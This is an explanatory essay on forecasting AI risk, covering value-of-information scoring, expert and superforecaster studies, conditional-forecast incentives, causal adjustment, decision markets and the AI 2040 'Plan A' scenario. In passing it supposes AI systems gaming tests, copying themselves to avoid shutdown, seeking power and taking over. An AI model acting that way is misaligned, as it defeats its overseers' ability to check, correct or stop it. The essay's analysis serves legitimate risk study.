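| Product of the three steps | Chance if the errors are independent | Chance if all three are high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 2.4% | 3 in 8 | 0 |
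| 7.2% | 3 in 8 | 0 |
| 21.6% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| Average | 6.4% | 11.2% |

If the errors are independent, the average equals the product of the three midpoints (40% × 40% × 40%). If they rise and fall together, the average is almost twice as high. The same effect appears in the table of 1,000 companies. An analyst who can't tell whether a company's oversight is weak or strong should calculate the probability of the whole chain for each case (12% and 0.2%), and only then average the two to get 6.1%.

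Errors about AI are often correlated. Someone who underestimates how suddenly new abilities can appear may be too optimistic both about making systems safe and about stopping them once they misbehave. Applied risk models often draw thousands of random values from the range for each step, but drawing each step separately treats the errors as independent. Carlsmith tried a rough version of this and noted that it narrowed his range but missed some of the correlations.

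People also make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and his co-authors cite experiments in which people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, giving ranges meant to have a 50% chance of being right. None of the seven ranges included the actual height. A committee that reviewed a major American study of nuclear reactor safety was certain the study had understated its uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much.

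An analyst with limited time should work first on the step with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest estimates. Narrowing a range of 90% to 98% would hardly change the product of the probabilities, whereas the reviewers' probabilities for Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of building safe systems differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

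## Finding the early events that should change a forecast

Nobody can check a forecast of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 in time for the answer to be useful. Forecasters therefore look for *indicators*, which are early, observable events that should raise or lower the probability of a later outcome, whether or not they help cause it. In the worked example, a check by outside researchers could be an indicator long before any user reports a defect.

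### Measuring how informative a question is

A good indicator would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, combines the two in a single number. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, call it the *value of information*. It is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a forecaster expects to lose by learning the answer to a question. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

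H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives one company's next model a 10% chance of a serious defect. Outside researchers are about to check whether the company's AI assistant has produced results that pass the company's tests but fail the researchers' own. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they will find such a result. Finding one would raise the forecast to 30%, and finding none would lower it to 5%. These figures are invented.

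| | Probability | Forecast of a defect | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | | 10% | 0.469 |
| The check finds a hidden failure | 20% | 30% | 0.881 |
| The check finds nothing | 80% | 5% | 0.286 |
| Average after the check | | 10% | 0.405 |

The check is worth 0.469 − 0.405, or about 0.064 bits. Learning for certain whether the model has a defect would be worth 0.469 bits, the most any question could be worth, so the check removes about 14% of the uncertainty on average. McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage to compare questions because a forecaster who is already nearly certain has little uncertainty to lose.

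Finding a hidden failure would actually leave the forecaster less certain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The uncertainty falls only on average. McCaslin and colleagues use an equivalent formula that gives each answer a value of its own. If an answer moves the forecast from p to q, its value is:

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A hidden failure is worth 0.222 bits and a clean result 0.024 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these also come to 0.064.

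The two conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition, must average to the original 10%, so an analyst can ask for three of the four probabilities and calculate the fourth.

A dramatic event can be too unlikely to make a good indicator, like the nuclear attack on Tokyo in the earlier example. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone leaks a memo in which managers admit they knew about a fault, and that the leak would raise the forecast to 90%. Asking whether the memo will leak is worth only 0.0025 bits, about a twenty-fifth as much as the outside check.

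### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, usually for about an hour each. Each person first answered the study's *ultimate question* by estimating the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that could happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance of happening, and would greatly increase that probability. Assuming this event had happened, the interviewee looked for another that could happen by 2050 and a third by 2070. People who expected faster progress could choose earlier dates.

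The result is a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how the forecast changes if an event does or doesn't happen. It is a simple kind of *Bayesian network*, a diagram that joins variables with arrows and gives the probabilities of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Interviewees learned the basics in about 10 minutes, but they tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers suspected that their own interviewing technique had encouraged this.

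The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions. One was whether AI systems would deprive people of ordinary rights by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers, and rankings from five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well, to shorten the list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 experts each answered a random selection. The researchers could then compare the superforecasters' answers to 13 questions from the interviews with their answers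 to 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold.

| Question | Origin | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, will AI unintentionally kill over a million people, with experts finding that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| By 2030, will AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money? | Interviews | 3.6% |
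| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.7% |
| By 2050, will developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power? | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.3% |
| Will machines match human intelligence before 2040? | Platforms | 0.1% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

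The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. The researchers chose them partly on the basis of quick forecasts from the same eight people who later scored the questions, but chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The platforms also weren't trying to find indicators of extinction.

With so few people, one opinion can also determine a result. One superforecaster produced most of the score for the question about voting and money. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The event therefore accounted for half of the total extinction risk this person estimated, and learning the answer would remove 25% of their uncertainty. Without this person, the average reduction would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.6%.

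The shortlisting wasn't reliable either. The researchers had originally eliminated the question about a million deaths, which later scored highest. As a test, they also included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the rankings, and the experts rated it the second most informative of those resolving by 2030.

The experts put the probability of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The two groups also found different questions useful. The most informative question for the experts was whether an AI that was both highly capable and apparently aligned would exist by 2070. It removed 15% of their uncertainty, but less than 0.4% of the superforecasters'. Only six experts answered it, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

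Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. On average, they thought extinction would be about 11 times as likely as they currently believed if all four events happened, and about a third as likely if none did. Their average forecast of extinction had risen to 0.94% since the main survey, mostly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or the work of thinking through the scenarios, might explain the change. Imagining scenarios also raised people's estimates in Tetlock's study of Canada and Japan, but here the forecasters had to make the probabilities of the 16 combinations add up to 100%.

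### Why near-term questions did little to settle the disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023, they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

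Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to policymakers' response to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

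The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions and tested the most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers for four of these questions. "Risk" is the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
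|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

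The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other as one person's figures would be. Still, they show that each group would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. The median member of either group would learn nothing about the risk from a testing law.

To find out which questions would reduce the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a concerned participant and a sceptic would expect to be after learning the answer to each one. The first question in the table was one of the best. For the median pair, it would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

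Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The participants also considered the questions one at a time. Several surprising answers together might close more of the gap, but the study didn't measure this.

A larger reason may be that the two groups disagree about what happens after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do something terrible, such as causing extinction or halving the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics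 expected this by 2450. The events of a single decade can't do much to settle that disagreement.

More careful thought can reverse an indicator's effect on a forecast. Participants first spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause a series of increasingly deadly incidents. The concerned group's median risk was 37% if it did and 23% if it didn't. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, the figures were 17% and 23%. We can't tell how much of the change came from the new wording. The Forecasting Research Institute later told a reader that the concerned group gave the lower figure of 17% mostly because such incidents might make people take the danger more seriously.

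### What forecasters did when results arrived

Most of the near-term questions in both studies remain open until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

A study of biological risk provides an earlier test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

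Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, as one would expect after people learned that the models were less helpful than they had thought. Parry and colleagues don't compare each person's change with that person's earlier conditional forecast, so the study can't show whether individuals changed their estimates as they had said they would.

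The forecasters also considered what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models might find. If 25% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A new trial could test whether the forecasters would respond that way.

So far, resolved questions have provided little evidence about which camp is right about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve from a tournament held in 2022. One asked about AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts in the field had given 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term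 risks. In a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

Some forecasters have since changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The scale measures the size of the impact, so a higher rating doesn't mean that someone has become more worried.

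The panel's near-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage 3.1-hour tasks.

### Scoring a forecast when its condition never occurs

Metaculus scores only the half of a conditional pair whose condition comes true. This gives forecasters less reason to take care over each half, but they still can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs.

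Suppose the platform uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the worked example, the forecaster believes a defect is 30% likely if the outside check finds a hidden failure. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting 50% gives 0.25, so the honest report improves the expected score by 0.04.

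The platform will score this forecast only if the check finds a hidden failure, which has a probability of 20%, so the expected benefit of honesty is only 0.008. For a condition with a probability of 1%, it would be 0.0004. Few people would spend an hour on research for that, and anyone who wanted attention could make an extreme claim about an unlikely condition with little risk of being proved wrong.

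A platform can avoid cancelled forecasts by asking about the combinations of events.

| | Defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| The check finds a hidden failure | 6% | 14% |
| The check finds nothing | 4% | 76% |

Exactly one of the four combinations will happen, so the platform can always score the whole set. The conditional forecast is 6% / (6% + 14%), which is again 30%. This works less well for rare conditions. If a condition has a probability of 0.2%, and the condition and outcome together have a probability of 0.1%, the conditional forecast is 50%. Changing the 0.1% to 0.05% would halve the conditional forecast but hardly affect the expected score.

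Forecasters' incentives become worse when someone uses the forecasts to decide whether the condition will hold. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that a serious defect is 12% likely if the company audits its assistant's work and 36% likely if it doesn't, as in the invented figures used earlier. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.11 with an audit and 0.23 without one. The forecaster therefore expects a better (lower) score if the company audits, and can encourage an audit by claiming that the probability of a defect without one is 90%. If the company then audits, nobody will test the false claim.

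Here the lie favours the safer choice, but the forecaster is rewarded for steering the company towards whichever option is easier to predict. An option with a 95% chance of ending in a defect would have an expected score of about 0.05, better than either of the others.

The company could remove this incentive by making the decision slightly random. For example, it could take the option it prefers after seeing the forecasts 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. It would then divide each score by the probability of the option it took, so a score from the rare option would be multiplied by 20. On average, both forecasts would matter equally, whichever option the company preferred. But the company would have to skip some audits it believed were worthwhile, and no government would accept a similar arrangement for a decision that might cause a catastrophe.

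If the outcome is in 2100, neither forecast in a conditional pair will be scored for decades. In 2030, researchers can check whether the indicator occurred and whether forecasters updated as they had said they would. This tests their consistency but not their accuracy. Someone who said they would move from 1% to 3%, and did, might have been wrong both times. A consistent forecaster might also have good reason to depart from the stated figure, because other things will have happened by then.

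AI forecasters face the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already asks several models how the risk of various catastrophes would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Models can answer far more of these questions than a panel of people could, but most of the answers will never be scored, because AI will advance at only one speed.

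## Separating what a condition causes from what it signals

In any given year, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die as people with low levels. An insurer could use that figure to predict who will die. But taking vitamin D may reduce the risk by much less, because people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner, and to smoke less. As the blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk a little.

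The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between *seeing* and *doing*. P(Y given X) is the probability of Y once we have seen that X holds. P(Y given do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone chooses to make X hold (an *intervention*). Forecasters who only want to predict need P(Y given X), but a developer or legislator deciding whether to change a design condition needs P(Y given do(X)).

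The two probabilities can differ because X and Y may go together even if X doesn't cause Y. Y may cause X, or some other factor, a *confounder*, may cause both. Suppose forecasters think an AI catastrophe is more likely if governments pause AI development than if they don't. They may believe that pausing is dangerous, or that governments would pause only after something had gone badly wrong. Either belief could produce this forecast, but only the first is a reason not to pause.

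### Careful companies audit more

In the worked example, a company audits its AI research assistant by re-running a random sample of the assistant's results. Of 1,000 hypothetical companies with such an assistant, half are careful and half are careless. Careful companies audit 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. Careful companies also release fewer defective models for other reasons, such as giving reviewers more time. These figures and those in the table are invented.

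A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each cause to its effect. This one has three:

- carefulness → audit
- carefulness → serious defect
- audit → serious defect

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. A Bayesian network looks similar, but its arrows may show only which variables help to predict others.

| Companies | Number | Defect rate | Number with a serious defect |
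|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, audited | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Careful, not audited | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Careless, audited | 100 | 14% | 14 |
| Careless, not audited | 400 | 16% | 64 |

Of the 500 companies that audit, 30 have a serious defect, or 6%. Of the 500 that don't, 70 do, or 14%. A forecaster who knows only that a company audits should therefore give a 6% probability of a serious defect. But making audits compulsory would cut the 14% rate only to 12%, not to 6%, because an audit lowers the rate by two percentage points whether or not a company is careful. The rest of the gap exists because most companies that audit are careful.

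If a law makes every company audit, carefulness no longer affects which companies do so. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from carefulness to audit and leaves the other two in place. We can find the new defect rate by taking the rate for each kind of company and weighting it by that kind's share of *all* companies:

P(defect given do(audit)) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 14% = 9%

P(defect given do(no audit)) = 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 16% = 11%

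Statisticians call this *adjustment* for a confounder. If the confounder Z can take several values z, the general formula is:

P(Y given do(X)) = the sum over all z of P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability replaces P(z) with P(z given X). Because 80% of the companies that audit are careful, it is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%, which is what the forecaster observed.

The law would lower the overall rate by even less than the drop from 11% to 9%. Half the companies already audit, so the rate is 10% now, and making the others audit would lower it to 9%.

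Most of an effect can remain after adjustment. In the earlier table of eight possible futures, a close rival made audits rarer and defects more common. The probability of a defect was 12% with an audit and 36% without. Adjusting for the rival changes these to 15% and 30%, so in that example an audit would still halve the risk.

The calculation works only if the analyst can measure the confounder, which here is how careful each company is. No public register records this, and a substitute such as spending on safety staff would capture only part of the difference. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create an error. If audits prevent defects by prompting staff to fix faults, comparing only companies that fixed the same number of faults would hide the benefit. Comparing only companies in the news could exaggerate the benefit, because if journalists cover a company only when it is audited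 or its model fails, every unaudited company in the news will have had a failure.

The 14% for careless companies that audit also comes from companies that chose to audit. Companies that audit only because the law requires it might do the minimum and find fewer faults. A randomised trial of compulsory audits would measure their effect directly. Developers can run similar experiments on AI systems by varying how they train them, but nobody can randomly assign governments to treaties.

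### Betting on the consequences of a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract trades at 30 cents, traders think the event is roughly 30% likely. In a *conditional* market, the operator cancels every trade and refunds the money if a stated condition doesn't hold.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such markets to inform their decisions. For example, Tesla's board could open one market on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk and another on the price if it keeps him. Hanson calls the version for governments *futarchy*. Citizens would vote on goals, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders thought most likely to achieve them.

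Dynomight argues that the prices would reflect what traders would expect on learning that Musk had been fired, which can differ from the effect of firing him. Traders may expect a lower share price if the board fires Musk because they think a falling price would get him fired. The board can rule this out by asking about a firing next week and the share price in six months. But traders may also have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would seem more credible, and traders would worry that she might harm Tesla in other ways. They could therefore bid less for Tesla shares on the condition that Musk is fired, even if they thought his replacement would be slightly better.

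A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the same point with an imaginary market that put the chance of a nuclear attack at one in three if Hillary Clinton was elected. But the election and the attack were linked only because both depended on whether Kim Jong-un still ruled North Korea.

A board that asked traders about audits would have this problem. If the traders didn't know whether the company was careful, they would treat a decision to audit as a sign of care. With the invented figures above, they would pay about 6 cents for a contract on a defect with an audit and 14 cents for one without. Traders who already knew the company was careful would pay 4 cents and 6 cents for the same contracts, which is the comparison the board needs.

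Promising to follow the prices isn't enough to solve the problem, even if it means the board's hidden motives no longer matter. Dynomight shows why with a bent coin. Suppose a trader thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose someone will scan the coin and cancel the bet if the chance of heads is below 50%. The trader should then pay up to 60 cents, because the bet will stand only if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A market price can act like the scan, since other traders may know more about the coin.

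This can put options in the wrong order. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of being the kind that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being the kind that always lands tails. When the market closes, the operator flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. A trader should pay more for a contract on coin B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads. If B turns out to be the kind that always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If not, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

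Dynomight also proves that no system of payouts can fix this if a low enough price cancels all the bets. Suppose two traders agree about how often a policy's price will be high enough and what will happen when it is, and disagree only about what the policy would do when the price is too low. They get their money back in that case, so they would pay the same for a contract despite disagreeing about how well the policy would work overall.

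### What the tests found

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction platform Manifold, ran the coin test with real traders. Bailey revealed which kind of coin B was 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the platform's newsletter, traders pushed coin B's price up to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. That price was a badly misleading estimate of coin B's chance of landing heads.

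But the rule would still have led to a good decision. Traders would learn about coin B before the market closed, so the operator would flip coin B only if it always landed heads, and would otherwise flip coin A. The chance of heads would be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, which is higher than from always flipping coin A or always flipping coin B.

In reply, Dynomight described a version in which the distortion can last until the market closes. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the operator reveals coin B's type. Before either happens, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, so if the market closed before the reveal, the operator would flip coin B even though coin A is slightly better. The loss is only one percentage point here but can be much larger. If coin B had just a 45% chance of being the good kind, the contract would be worth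 about 62 cents, and the operator would still flip it instead of the 60% coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that taking these prices at face value would be a mistake. He says he has discussed the problem, which he calls *decision selection bias*, since 1999. It arises when someone makes the decision using information that came out after traders set the prices. He proposes asking traders just before the decision. If the date is uncertain, the organisation can hold a new market at each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

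The Manifold newsletter calls the coin test an edge case, because real policies don't have precisely known odds or a secret that comes out just before the vote. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which democracies have to guard against but which doesn't make democracy useless. In another Manifold test, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a person who fixed each move before trading began. The traders won 4–3. Random guessing would win such a match about half the time, so the result is hardly evidence for decision markets, and the newsletter doesn't take it seriously either.

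A third test, *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, scored markets on how well they had predicted the results of two medical-style randomised experiments that the author ran on himself. A result of 0.836 bits multiplies the odds of the favourable hypothesis over its rival by about 1.8. The author admits that the statistical method was very bad and that he partly wanted an amusing title.

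Older evidence comes from Ford, where employees in the 2000s traded on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay that argues against decision markets, cites a study that found employees far too optimistic about features trading at low and middling prices. The essay suggests that traders saw a decision to test a feature as a sign that managers knew something good about it. This is plausible, but Ford may also have cancelled trades on features it never showed to customers, which would have made bets on weak features less risky.

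### Three ways to get causal answers

Asking just before the decision works only if the people deciding know nothing important that the traders don't. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade, or publishing what they know. He also thinks the distortion would rarely reverse the market's advice. Either remedy might be realistic for a company choosing a chief executive, but would be harder for a treaty on AI, since governments negotiate in secret and may learn something alarming about an AI system on the day they sign.

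The essay against futarchy argues that the distortion can persist even when prices alone determine the decision. Suppose a proposal to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square would waste half a billion dollars. Traders might assume that the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. They would then expect the country to be richer if it built the bull, and bids based on that expectation would get the bull approved. By the same reasoning, traders could reject a useful bailout because approving one would suggest a coming crisis. The essay concedes that traders might just as easily see the bull as a sign of desperation. It shows that decision markets could go wrong in this way, but nobody has tested how often they would.

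Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Hanson suggests rejecting 5% of the changes the market would otherwise approve, which does less harm than adopting changes that look harmful. But according to the essay, so little randomness would barely weaken the link between a policy and the circumstances that led to it. If traders approve the bull in 90% of good economies, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers that share only to 88%.

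A stricter rule would cancel every bet unless a coin toss made the decision. The coin toss can't depend on the economy, so the remaining bets would measure the policy's effect. But the essay points out that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose the government uses a coin toss 1% of the time and otherwise usually awards a contract to the bidder with the higher price. A bidder who pushes up its own price could win the contract about 79% of the time while risking its money only 0.5% of the time. Manipulation is a more serious objection than the essay's other one, that prices would become non-causal again as soon as officials acted on them. That objection seems wrong, because what officials do in the other 99% of cases has no effect on whether a bet pays out.

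Forecasters can also specify the background facts in the question. They could ask how likely a defect is if a company with a given safety budget and record audits only because a court unexpectedly orders it to, rather than just "if the company audits". A forecaster then has no reason to treat the audit as a sign that the company is careful. This remedy takes the least effort and doesn't need a market. But each added fact makes the condition less likely to occur, and if it doesn't occur, nobody can score the forecast.

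### *AI 2040* as a forecast about a choice

Some scenarios already describe the results of an intervention. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The project calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but describes the effects that follow as predictions. In Pearl's notation, these predictions are conditional on do(Plan A). The project also wrote the story to subject its own policy to scenario scrutiny.

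In the story, companies declare their stocks of AI chips, countries inspect each other's data centres, and all new training stops for a time. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it public. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, and developers then pause until 2040 to work on making it trustworthy. Without the agreement, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. To deter cheating, each country builds new data centres where its rival could seize or destroy them, an arrangement the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

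Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would. Other countries behave naturally and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario therefore assumes the American offer and predicts that China will accept it. It also assumes that the United States keeps choosing well for more than a decade, so it is conditional on a long series of interventions and not only on signing an agreement in 2029.

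The project also sketches alternatives, which Eli Lifland compares in a supplement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese firm Timewell, reports the estimates below. The first three columns of figures show Lifland's medians, assuming that someone attempts each plan starting in early 2029. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

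| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
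| C: the leading company gives up some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The table has no estimates for Plan S, an indefinite halt. The authors say it might be better than Plan A, but expect a halt to collapse eventually, with less safety research done in the meantime. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

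Some of the gap between 72% and 25% probably comes from the kind of government that would choose Plan A over a race, rather than from the choice itself. Governments that would adopt Plan A are probably more worried about AI and more competent than those that would race, which would help them whichever plan they followed. "Assuming someone attempts Plan A" could mean the few futures in which governments come to want it, or an ordinary future in which they somehow adopt it.

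An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose governments are determined to control AI in 200 of 1,000 futures. They adopt Plan A in 80 of those 200 futures and in 20 of the other 800. They race in the remaining 900.

| | Determined governments | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of avoiding takeover in a race | 50% | 20% |

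Humanity avoids a takeover in 74% of the futures with Plan A and 24% of those with a race, a gap of 50 percentage points. If we instead impose each plan on all 1,000 futures, the figures are 56% and 26%, a gap of 30 points. Plan A is still much better in this example, but two-fifths of its apparent advantage came from the kind of government that chose it.

A president also can't choose Plan A outright, only offer it to China. If an offer had a 40% chance of leading to a deal (an invented figure) and a refusal led to Plan D, Lifland's estimates would imply about a 44% chance of avoiding a takeover after the offer, well above the 25% for Plan D but well below the 72% for Plan A.

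The authors agree more about Plan A than about the alternative, Plan D. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Kokotajlo therefore seems to expect Plan A to raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt by no more than 26, although the Plan D figures rest on looser assumptions. Much of their disagreement about the plan's value comes from disagreement about how dangerous a race would be.

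Estimates for plans with the same name may also depend on different conditions. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a Plan A, whereas the 2026 estimates imply 19% to 30%. But the 2025 version allowed ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capability, while the increase takes about six years in Lifland's comparison.

### Which assumptions the critics dispute

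Plan A depends on inspectors finding nearly all the world's AI chips. Alexander puts the share at 98.5%, while in the scenario each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Alexander reports a calculation that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its aims within about that time.

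One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned its view that China would have little reason to run a secret project because the chance of success would be below 10%. The reader argued that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project never won. Another reader expected new kinds of hardware to make AI so efficient that inspectors could no longer find it by looking for giant data centres.

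In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader similarly objected that limits on data centres may not matter if researchers publish a much more efficient algorithm for training AI. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, but it also makes research public so that outsiders can check it. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to stricter limits on sharing ideas if the political will existed, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

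The deal also has to survive changes of government. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal's stability depends on both countries staying convinced that rapid AI progress would be unacceptably dangerous. A new president may not share that view, and destroying data centres would immediately harm the country's own citizens and companies. This objection applies even if everyone supports the plan in 2029. A forecast conditional on signing the agreement should include the chance that it later collapses, while one conditional on good American choices until 2040 leaves out much of that risk.

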